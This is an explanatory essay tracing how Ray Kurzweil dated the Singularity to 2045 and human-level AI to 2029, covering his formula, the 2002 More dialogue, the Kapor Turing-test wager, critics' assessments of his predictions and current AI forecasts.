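# How Ray Kurzweil Came to Date the Singularity to 2045

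## What dates did Kurzweil give before 2005, and when did 2045 first appear?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who predicts that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that a "Singularity" will follow in 2045. In 1965, as a teenager, he went on the television show *I've Got a Secret* with a home-built computer that composed music. The profile *Kurzweil's law* (2001) recounts that after graduating from MIT he started companies that sold reading machines for the blind, digital pianos and voice-control software. He began forecasting to help his business. He had concluded that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, so he started modelling trends in computing and communications to time his own better.

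Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean a period of technological change so fast and deep that unenhanced humans, people with no machine intelligence joined to their brains, cannot follow it. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the book that made the idea famous, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that in this period "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He also wrote that growth rates would stay finite throughout. The change would seem like a rupture only to unenhanced humans, because people who had merged with their technology would keep up.

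### The idea before Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Astrophysicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history. He reportedly said that accelerating technology seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark is known only from a colleague's recollection, and it concerns the pace of change and doesn't mention superhuman machines.

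In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The better machine could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

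Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, linked the word "Singularity" to greater-than-human intelligence in a 1983 magazine article, a 1986 novel and a 1993 symposium paper. He thought the Singularity would arrive as soon as such intelligence did, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and wrote in the paper that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil later kept the word but treated the two as separate events, which led to his date of 2045 for the Singularity.

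### A fifty-year range in 1990

In his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil (1990) used the Turing test as his yardstick, and the only event to put a date on was a machine passing it. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected a machine to pass by 2000.

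Kurzweil doubted that success would come on any single day. Kurzweil, in *Passing the Turing Test*, a three-page section of the book, separated four levels:

- Programs arguably match people within narrow fields such as chess or medical diagnosis. He thought computers were already there.
- Computers match or beat people at a wide variety of tasks, and people rely on them to do so. He expected this around the end of the century.
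- A single system arguably passes the full test, but critics dispute the method. He expected the first such reports between 2000 and 2010, and several decades of argument after that.
- "No reasonable person familiar with the field" questions that computers can pass.

Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, and so show human-level intelligence, between 2020 and 2070. Turing had allowed 50 years for this, while Kurzweil's range implied a wait of 70 to 120 years. Kurzweil thought Turing's estimate was not bad for such a distant forecast and admitted that his own might be no better. The same range appears as the last entry in *Chronology*, the book's timeline.

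Kurzweil's later summaries of his 1990 forecast give a narrower range than the forecast did. In *The Singularity Is Near* he recalled that the 1990 book had put machine intelligence indistinguishable from human intelligence "within the first half of the twenty-first century". In a talk of 2001 or early 2002 he remembered the range as 2020 to 2050 and added that he had basically not changed his view. The 1990 chronology does give the range 2020 to 2050, but for telephone calls with lifelike three-dimensional images, one line above the entry for machine intelligence. Perhaps he mixed up the two entries. Both summaries omit the last twenty years of the original range, which anyone crediting him with an unchanged forecast since 1990 would need to include.

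The 1990 book stops at equality between machines and people. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that he had found it hard at the time to look beyond that outcome.

### The 1999 timeline

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil looked further ahead and replaced the wide range of dates with single years. By then he had a theory, the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. In the 1990 chronology he had written that computing power per unit of cost doubled every 18 to 24 months, but by 1999 he had computers doubling in speed every 12 months.

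Kurzweil judged the most advanced computers of 1999 to be about a million times simpler than the human brain. A factor of a million is twenty doublings, so at one doubling a year the gap closes in twenty years, which gives his date of "around the year 2020". At the older pace it would take thirty to forty years. An error in his estimate of the brain's complexity matters less than the doubling rate, because the one or two orders of magnitude he allowed either way would move the date by three to seven years at one doubling a year.

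The book has a chapter each for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and a timeline at the back that covers a few more years. Its main measure is price-performance, which Kurzweil gives as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 of computing buys.

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. By 2019, the same money would buy roughly the computing ability of one human brain, and there would be reports of computers passing the Turing test, though experts would reject the tests as too weak. This 2019 forecast is close to the third of his 1990 levels, but about a decade later.

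In Kurzweil's 1999 entry for 2029, $1,000 buys the capacity of about 1,000 brains. Machines routinely pass "apparently valid" Turing tests, but people still dispute whether they equal human intelligence in all its variety. This falls short of the undisputed pass he had described in 1990. The machines also claim to be conscious, and people largely accept the claim.

After that the entries are further apart. The 2049 entry describes food made by nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and swarms of tiny robots that project images of people and objects into ordinary space. In 2072 engineers begin to work at a scale a thousand times smaller. The next entry, for 2099, describes a "strong trend" toward a merger of human thinking with machine intelligence. Humans and computers are no longer clearly distinct, and people without neural implants cannot converse meaningfully with those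 who have them.

That description of 2099 already contains much of what Kurzweil later called the Singularity. In 2005 he wrote that no distinction between human and machine would remain after the Singularity. But the 1999 timeline gives no date for a Singularity, and the description of 2099 does not show when the merger began, which could have been at any point in the seventy years that the book has no chapter on. In an interview from the same spring, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, Kurzweil said that by 2029 it would be possible to scan a person's brain and re-create its processes in a computer, and that by 2040 this would be routine. He gave no year for any larger break.

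The word "Singularity" appears in neither the prologue nor the chapter summaries of the 1999 book. (An unofficial online copy opens with a verse by two fans about the "Event Horizon of the Singularity".) Kurzweil expected that by 2050, $1,000 would buy as much computing as all human brains together, but he gave that year no special name.

### From "a few decades" to 2045

Kurzweil adopted the name "Singularity" in 2001, when he wrote in the essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence "within a few decades" and that this would lead to the Singularity. His book *The Singularity Is Near* had its title by November of that year. The profile *Kurzweil's law* gave its expected publication date as 2002, but it came out in 2005.

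In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil narrowed the date to "somewhere right before the middle of the 21st century". The talk is undated, but he mentions that he is 53. Wikipedia gives his birthday as 12 February 1948, so he must have given the talk between February 2001 and February 2002. He explained that he now needed a further date because his predictions in 1990 had ended with machines matching people, and he had since begun to ask what human life would be like after that.

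The year 2045 appears in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange on Kurzweil's website dated 26 February 2002. Max More is a philosopher and an early advocate of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. He distinguished three meanings of "Singularity": a wall, past which nobody can usefully predict; a runaway, in which machines leave humans behind; and a surge, a historically brief but continuous passage from human to posthuman life. More expected the surge. Kurzweil replied that his laws of technological evolution implied at least that much "during the first half of this century".

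In 1999, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued over the mathematics of whether computing power would become infinite at a particular date or grow rapidly while staying finite. Let W stand for the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V for computing power, and suppose that computing power sets the rate at which knowledge grows, so that dW/dt = V. If power is proportional to knowledge (V = W, leaving out constants), both grow exponentially and never become infinite. Moravec objected that inventions tend to multiply one another's effects, which suggests V = e^W. The solution is then V = −1/t, with t negative before the critical date, and computing power becomes infinite when t reaches zero. The two men agreed that the first assumption was too pessimistic and the second too optimistic. Kurzweil settled on growth that stops just short of infinity, so his date is not the point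 at which an equation gives infinite computing power.

When Kurzweil asked More for a date, More answered that he could not give one "with any precision". He accepted that computers would have the raw power of a brain by about 2030, but he was not convinced that superhuman intelligence would follow at once. He argued that practice lags behind invention, citing businesses that had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s. He would commit only to a window from 2020 to 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. He also thought exact dates did harm by inviting people to wait for the Singularity as they might wait for the Rapture. He already saw advocates of longer life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they counted on medicine to cure ageing first.

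Kurzweil gave the 2045 date to clear up a misunderstanding. He had described what he called a conservative case, in which machines match and then quickly exceed biological intelligence before 2030. More took this to mean a posthuman transition by 2030, well before More's own guess. Kurzweil answered that their views were much closer than that. He did expect a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029, and had just made a public bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. But passing the test "does not represent the Singularity", he wrote, because it would not immediately alter human identity. Biotechnology, nanotechnology, brain reverse engineering (working out how the brain computes, to copy it), virtual reality and several other technologies would all need "a while longer" to mature. He wrote, "I estimate the Singularity at around 2045," which by his own count was about five years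 from More's estimate.

This reasoning explains reasonably well why the Singularity should come after 2029, since a program that converses like a person does not change human brains, and Kurzweil's Singularity is a change in people as much as in machines. But it does not explain the sixteen-year gap, and nothing in the passage rules out 2038 or 2060. According to a growth formula in the same dialogue, $1,000 will buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049, and one cent will buy the same amounts around 2037 and 2059. None of these dates is 2045, and Kurzweil does not connect his estimate to any of them. In 2002 he presented the date as a judgement about how long a group of technologies would take to mature. He did not publish a numerical threshold for it until 2005.

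The dialogue is the earliest known statement of 2045, published three years before the book usually credited with it. An earlier one may exist. In the Edge talk, Kurzweil gave a date within a few years of 2045, and he may well have had 2045 in mind before he wrote it down for More.

| Year | Source | What Kurzweil dated | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | *The Age of Intelligent Machines* | A computer passes the Turing test beyond reasonable dispute | 2020–2070 |
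| 1999 | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | $1,000 buys one brain's computing | 2019 |
| 1999 | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | Machines routinely pass "apparently valid" Turing tests | 2029 |
| 1999 | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | "Strong trend" toward a merger of human and machine thinking | By 2099 |
| 2001 | "The Law of Accelerating Returns" | Machines surpass human intelligence, leading to the Singularity | "Within a few decades" |
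| 2001 or early 2002 | Kurzweil's Edge talk | The Singularity | Just before mid-century |
| February 2002 | More and Kurzweil | The Singularity | Around 2045 |

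## How did Kurzweil calculate 2045?

Kurzweil published a calculation for 2045 in his 2005 book. It compares the computing power the world will buy in one year with that of all human brains, and dates the Singularity to the year when the first is a billion times the second. The result depends almost entirely on how quickly computing gets cheaper, for which Kurzweil had published a curve in 2001.

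### The law of accelerating returns

In Kurzweil's law, each generation of technology helps to build the next, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil adds that as computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it, and the extra money speeds up work on the next generation. The growth rate itself then rises, and he calls the result double exponential growth.

In Kurzweil's argument with Moravec, ordinary exponential growth came from V = W and dW/dt = V, where V is computing power and W is the knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose total spending on computing also grows, as e^(ct), and knowledge grows in proportion to spending times power. Then dW/dt = e^(ct) × W, and the solution is W = exp(e^(ct)/c), an exponential inside an exponential. In 2001 Kurzweil gave an incorrect solution, whose exponent grows only as t², but he printed the right one in the appendix to the 2005 book.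 The mistake did not affect his dates, because he took those from a curve fitted to real machines.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted the speed of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, in instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upward. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. It had taken ninety years for $1,000 to buy the first million instructions per second, and by 2001 the speed it could buy was growing by another million every day.

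The 49 machines span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these. Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as engineers exhaust the method. He argued that a new technology then takes over, so the S-curves join into one continuing exponential. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next.

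### The 2001 formula

Kurzweil summed up the data in a formula for the calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys:

log10(cps per $1,000) = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 1900, the exponent of 3.4 is 0, so the power equals 1 and the result is −5. $1,000 therefore bought 10^-5 cps, or one calculation about every 28 hours. For 2000, the result is 9.4, or 2.5 billion cps. For 2023, the exponent is 1.23, which gives a power of about 4.505. Multiplying that by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.0, so $1,000 buys about 10^16 cps. The same steps for 2049 give 26.2.

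The doubling time in this formula shrinks from about 2.8 years in 1930 to 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2049. As a result, the extrapolation covers more growth than the data behind it. Price-performance rises by a factor of about 10^14 over the twentieth century and nearly 10^17 in the next 49 years.

To turn computing power into dates, Kurzweil needed a figure for the brain. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 cps. Ten billion people would then have 2 × 10^26 cps between them. Setting the formula equal to these figures produced the four dates that he repeated in his exchange with More:

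| What it buys | For $1,000 | For one cent |
|---|---|---|
| The computing power of one brain | 2023 | 2037 |
| The computing power of the human race | 2049 | 2059 |

According to a note in the essay, from 2000 onward Kurzweil counted the simple calculations needed to simulate a neural connection, which he assumed were at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. He reckoned that a factor of a hundred equaled about six years of progress at the 2001 pace, and less later on.

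### The 2005 derivation

In the book, Kurzweil lowered his estimate for one brain to 10^16 cps. He drew on three estimates of the computing needed to do the job of one part of the brain. Moravec had calculated that matching the retina's image-processing circuitry takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as that circuitry, so the whole brain would need roughly 10^14. A model of how people locate sounds also pointed to 10^14, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum to 10^15. Kurzweil chose 10^16 to be on the safe side. He thought that copying a particular person's mind, neuron by neuron, might take 10^19.

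The derivation itself takes up only a few paragraphs, under the heading "Setting a Date for the Singularity". Kurzweil reasoned as follows:

1. Ten billion brains at 10^16 cps each make 10^26 cps for humanity.
2. The world spends more than $100 billion a year on computing, and this will rise to $1 trillion by 2030.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 cps, or perhaps 10^20 with specialised chips and the idle time of computers on the internet. A trillion dollars will therefore buy between 10^26 and 10^29 cps each year.
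4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps. A trillion dollars will then buy 10^35 cps a year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

He chose 2045 because of the last step. He wrote, "I set the date for the Singularity," and "set" is accurate because he had to choose the threshold before he could calculate a year.

Kurzweil considered dating the Singularity to the early 2030s but rejected the idea. By then, each year's new computers would roughly equal humanity in raw capacity, but he wrote that this did "not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". Yet he had just argued that equal capacity would favour the machines, because they would share skills and memories and run at full power all the time, while humanity makes poor use of its 10^26 cps. He did not explain why this advantage falls short of a profound expansion, or how large an expansion would have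 to be to count as profound.

### The gap between 2049 and 2045

Kurzweil's own formula does not give 2045. The arithmetic that follows uses his published figures but is neither his nor any critic's.

The "billion" in the threshold comes from the budget, because a trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000. Once $1,000 buys the computing power of the whole human race, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much. The billionfold threshold is therefore reached when $1,000 buys the human race's computing power, which Kurzweil had dated to 2049.

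For 2045, the formula gives 24.4, or about 2.4 × 10^24 cps per $1,000. This is roughly a fortieth of what the derivation requires. At that price, a trillion dollars would buy about 24 million times the capacity of humanity, far short of a billion times.

His lower brain estimate explains very little of the difference, because halving the figure only moves the milestone from early 2049 to late 2048. He also kept the same curve. The appendix to the 2005 book uses the same formula and constants, and again dates the milestone to 2049. A few pages before the derivation, in the same chapter, he gave a different date for the same event, writing that $1,000 of computing would exceed all human brains "by 2050".

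Kurzweil may have expected spending to keep rising. He projected that it would grow tenfold between 2005 and 2030, and at that rate it would reach about $4 trillion in 2045. This brings the threshold forward only to 2047. Specialised hardware could close the rest of the gap. Kurzweil thought chips designed for one repetitive task could be a thousand times better value, and applying that whole factor to the formula would put the threshold at about 2042. But he mentioned such chips only for the early 2030s, and the formula already includes his hundredfold allowance for cheap neural calculations, so adding the factor for chips may count some of the same savings twice. He may also have rounded the date.

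The exchange between More and Kurzweil, which gives both 2049 and 2045 without connecting them, appeared three years before the derivation. Kurzweil could therefore have chosen the billionfold threshold instead because it gave a date close to one he already had in mind.

The order alone does not prove this. In the 2002 exchange, Kurzweil already had the formula, the brain estimate and a figure of about a trillion dollars a year for computing, and he concluded that machines would be "many trillions of times more powerful" than biological intelligence by about mid-century. He may well have done a version of the 2005 calculation in private. A four-year discrepancy is also small for a forecast made forty years ahead. It matters mainly because a date as specific as 2045 looks like the result of a calculation, and this calculation gives 2049.

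### Is a billion the right threshold?

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs the argument in eight steps. Its main objection is that the threshold of a billion times all human intelligence seems arbitrary. The threshold might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. But it is much less clear why human life would be transformed by the changes of the mid-2040s and not by those of the early 2030s.

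The table shows how much the choice of threshold matters by applying Kurzweil's formula to other thresholds. It holds spending at $1 trillion a year and uses his 2005 figure for the brain.

| New computing each year, compared with all human brains | cps that $1,000 must buy | Year by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10^17 | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 10^20 | 2034 |
| A million times | 10^23 | 2042 |
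| A billion times | 10^26 | 2049 |
| A trillion times | 10^29 | 2055 |

(The formula reaches equality sooner than the book does, because in the derivation Kurzweil used a lower figure for the early 2030s than his own curve gives.)

The range from a thousand to a trillion covers 21 years, and the theory gives no reason to choose one row over another. Kurzweil himself used different factors. Earlier in the same chapter he described the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions", which by his formula would come around 2055. In *A singularity q + a*, a set of questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil (2005) described the Singularity as the point where machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people cannot follow. He then said this would happen in 2045 and gave the factor of a billion. But the speed at which people lose track of progress is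 a different quantity from the amount of computing on sale, and he offered no argument that both thresholds fall in the same year.

AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil counts the computing power the world produces in a year, although he means to compare humanity with all the computing power in existence. The group expects the two amounts to be fairly similar if hardware lasts only a few years, and on Kurzweil's curve they are. Production in the mid-2040s grows about 2.7-fold each year, so even if nobody ever discarded a computer, the total would be only about 1.6 times the latest year's output. Correcting the mistake would make the date about half a year earlier.

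Another minor gap AI Impacts lists is that machines can have some advantages over people, such as perfect memory and constant full-speed operation, without being better overall, because they may lack other abilities. The derivation counts only hardware. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough and argued separately that the software would be ready by 2029.

In the 2002 exchange, More objected that different parts of technology and society advance at different speeds, and that the slow ones hold back the fast. He had seen companies buy good software but fail to benefit from it because they did not change how their staff worked. He guessed that such problems might delay the transition by a couple of years, or perhaps by twenty. Kurzweil replied that people were adopting new technologies faster and faster. He also said that programmers' productivity was growing exponentially, but estimated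 that it doubled only about every six years. At that pace, it would rise roughly 140-fold between 2002 and 2045, while computing per dollar would rise by a factor of more than 10^14 under the formula.

### Does the curve level off?

Many critics doubt that the exponential growth can continue. The usual example is rabbits in Australia, which multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose lists of evolutionary milestones Kurzweil had used as evidence of acceleration, holds that what looks like exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve. This is hard to rule out because a standard S-curve, K/(1 + e^(−rt)), where K is the ceiling, is almost identical to the pure exponential K × e^(rt) long before its midpoint. Data from that early stretch fit both curves equally well, so they are of little use for estimating the ceiling.

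Kurzweil replied that the critics confuse a single technology with the whole succession. Computing kept improving after vacuum tubes levelled off. He argued that innovation, unlike a rabbit population, has "relatively unbounded" resources, because each generation of tools makes the next one easier to build and changing conditions keep supplying new problems and ideas. Physical limits exist, but he thought they were far away. He estimated that a one-kilogram computer could reach 10^42 cps without producing significant heat, compared with the 10^26 cps needed for the 2045 threshold, and that $1,000 would not buy 10^42 cps until about 2080.

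This is a good answer to the claim that physics forbids the forecast, but it is weaker on timing, which the date depends on. One computing technology has replaced another four times, all within a single century, and a fifth replacement could come late even if the physical limit on computing is very high. A ten-year delay in the successor to flat chips would push back every later date on the curve.

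Kurzweil also defended his dates by arguing that they barely depend on the brain estimate. If his estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, he wrote, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. A factor of a million would delay it by about fifteen years, and a factor of a billion by about twenty-one. A thousandfold error takes ten more doublings to make up, which is ten years at one doubling a year, and a little less if doublings keep getting faster. This argument accounts well for uncertainty about the brain, for which his own figures ranged from 10^14 to 10^19.

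But the defence depends on the assumed growth rate, and the date is far more sensitive to that rate. If computing had stopped accelerating in 2000 and doubled every year from the formula's value for that year, $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps in about 2055. If it had doubled every two years instead, $1,000 would not buy that much until about 2110.

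## Where does the 2029 date come from, and how has it fared?

Kurzweil has kept to 2029 as his year for human-level AI since 1999, but he now expects more to happen by then. In 1999 he thought machines would by 2029 pass "apparently valid" Turing tests while people still disputed whether they equalled humans. In his 2005 book he no longer allowed for that dispute. He expected computers to pass the test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans", in a passage quoted by AI Impacts. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him how long it would take to build a working artificial brain, Kurzweil replied, "I've consistently said 2029." But expecting more by the same year makes the forecast more optimistic, and in 1990 he had allowed until 2070 for a pass that no reasonable expert would question. The claim is bigger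 still on the jacket of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), according to which AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade.

### Software from the brain

In 2005 Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach his figure for the brain, 10^16 calculations per second, around 2010, and $1,000 machines to reach it by 2020. Japan's K computer became the first supercomputer to pass that speed in November 2011, about a year later than he expected.

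A fast computer still needs a program, and Kurzweil proposed to create one by reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that databases of scans and models were growing at about the same rate. Because researchers quickly turned new data into working models, he expected their understanding to grow exponentially too, giving them effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. Without having to copy any particular person's brain, engineers would learn the brain's methods and add them to existing AI tools, above all for recognising patterns, where people still beat machines.

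Kurzweil's own counts fit this account badly. In his 2002 exchange with More, Kurzweil reported that researchers had satisfactorily reverse-engineered at least two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. If the total is 300, getting there from 24 takes fewer than four doublings, so at one doubling a year researchers would have finished by about 2006. In 2005 he still counted "a couple dozen". These round numbers may hide some progress, but scans were apparently accumulating much faster than working models. He evidently didn't get the mid-2020s by extending a doubling rate for models. AI Impacts similarly objects that he argued software would develop fast but never measured its progress in years or compared it with that of hardware, so it is unclear why the two should be ready together.

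Kurzweil's timetable for fully reverse-engineering the brain also moved. In 2002 he called 2029 a conservative estimate, and in 2005 he called the mid-2020s conservative. By August 2010, according to Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), he thought a brain simulation might be two decades away. His date for human-level AI stayed at 2029 throughout.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, disputed that understanding grows exponentially. In "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 essay for *Technology Review*, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to get further, and the more complicated their theories become. Better scanners don't remove this difficulty, because a detailed picture of a circuit doesn't explain what the circuit does. Allen and Greaves expected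 people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen had overestimated how complicated the brain is. The genome holds the brain's design, and he calculated that it compresses to about 50 million bytes. That is far too few to describe trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. This is a fair answer to the claim that every circuit needs its own theory, but it does less to support his timetable. A short description can be very hard to understand, and the genome produces a working brain only together with the cells that read it and years of experience.

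AI advanced before neuroscientists understood the brain in detail. Large language models are artificial neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. Their units are loosely based on real neurons, but nobody derived the models from brain scans or from a theory of how each brain region works. Neuroscientists are still far from such a theory. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Kurzweil now credits AI's breakthroughs to new algorithms and big data.

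So Allen may well have been right about the brain, and Kurzweil may still be right about 2029. If he is, he will have been right for the wrong reason. His hardware argument has fared better than the rest, since training these networks takes vast amounts of computing, which had to become cheap first. But he expected the software in the 2020s rather than, say, the 2040s mainly because of his forecast for brain science, and a machine built some other way can't confirm that forecast.

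### The wager with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake. Their wager, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), is the first entry in the Long Now Foundation's register of long-term bets. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Turing had left most details of his test open. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled them in:

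- Three judges each interview four candidates by text message, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
- Each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and the computer must fool at least two of the three.
- Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

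The computer has to meet both conditions before the end of 2029. A three-person committee picks the judges and the human candidates. Each man names one member, and those two choose a third who holds a middle position.

The ranking requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because even a perfect imitation could fail a trial through bad luck. If the judges could only guess, the machine would land in the top two of four somewhat more than half the time, since ties count in its favour. However, a session has at least three trials, and the rules leave open how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil can also call for sessions before 2029 if he finds the money.

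In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that a machine without a body, feelings or awareness could not have human experiences, and that a smart judge could expose it by asking about them. He also doubted that a machine could learn enough from the scanned books Kurzweil planned to have it read. Kapor thought most human knowledge was tacit, meaning that people pick it up by living and never write it down. He thought a machine that learned only from books would be an idiot savant. He could imagine a computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which needs only stored facts, and IBM's Watson did so in 2011.

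Kurzweil answered the point about bodies in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, saying that machines would have them too, both real and virtual. The language models that came later mostly had neither kind. They learned to talk about hunger and embarrassment from what people had written, which counts against Kapor's claim about tacit knowledge, at least for passing as human in a chat.

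Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists, measured how well this works in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 284 people, a mix of students and paid online participants. In each round, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its rounds when it was instructed to play a shy young person immersed in internet culture, and in 36% without those instructions. Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, was chosen in 56% of its rounds. Judges chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

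Many of the judges asked about daily life, opinions and feelings, where Kapor expected a machine to fail. But they had five minutes for both conversations together, while the wager allows two hours for each, which gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer, set a long task or catch a contradiction. Jones and Bergen also used ordinary participants, whereas Kapor had in mind a clever judge determined to find the machine. Their result meets Turing's original description of the test but doesn't settle the bet.

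Kurzweil has rejected a claim that would have favoured him before. In 2014 the organisers of a London contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil published a transcript of his own, found the program lacking, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. He had made a similar forecast in 1990.

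The wager is still open. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and the 525 who have taken part give Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On a related question, about when a machine will pass a long test with informed judges trying to expose it, the central estimate is May 2029.

### How good were his earlier dates?

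The 1999 book makes many predictions for 2009 and 2019 that can now be checked, but how accurate they seem depends heavily on who grades them.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, which gave him a success rate of 86%. He marked 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. Earlier the same year he had counted 108 predictions in the same book, so even the number of predictions is a matter of judgement.

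John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) that most of the predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". In 2005, for example, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. This is false if read literally, but if it means that smartphones and other small devices would take over some of a computer's work, it was already coming true when he said it. His prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009 is a clearer case. Kurzweil scored it as true in a review of his predictions, yet in the same review he cited analysts who expected one leading type to make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

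In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. He recruited volunteers through two online forums, LessWrong and Reddit's futurology group, to rate the statements on a five-point scale from true to false. The nine who took part rated 42% of the statements they assessed as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers was harsher, rating 30% as true or weakly true and 57% as false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

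These percentages are rough too. The volunteers knew whose predictions they were marking, and some may not have known which products were already on sale. An easy statement also counted as much as a bold one. For example, one assessor recalled marking "intelligent roads are in use" as false and the next statement, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, as true. Even so, differences in counting can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 86% and 42%.

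In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 assessors, and the results were worse. The assessors rated about half the statements false, another 15% weakly false, and only 24% true or weakly true. They were unanimous on just five statements, all of which they rated false. Most of those five concerned lifelike virtual reality or projected images.

Kurzweil usually erred by expecting things too soon, particularly new hardware and virtual reality. If human-level AI followed the same pattern, it would arrive well after 2029. But his dates for software have sometimes been accurate. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997.

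### 2029 among current forecasts

When Kapor and Allen wrote, many specialists thought 2029 was far too early. Some specialists now forecast earlier dates, although they are not all predicting the same event.

| Who | What they date | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | A computer passes a strict Turing test | By the end of 2029 |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely 2027 |
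| Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), median expert | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| The same survey, median superforecaster | The same | 2047 |

The earliest date comes from the "Q3.5 Timelines Update" by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The update assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That date is earlier than Kurzweil's, even though the standard is higher.

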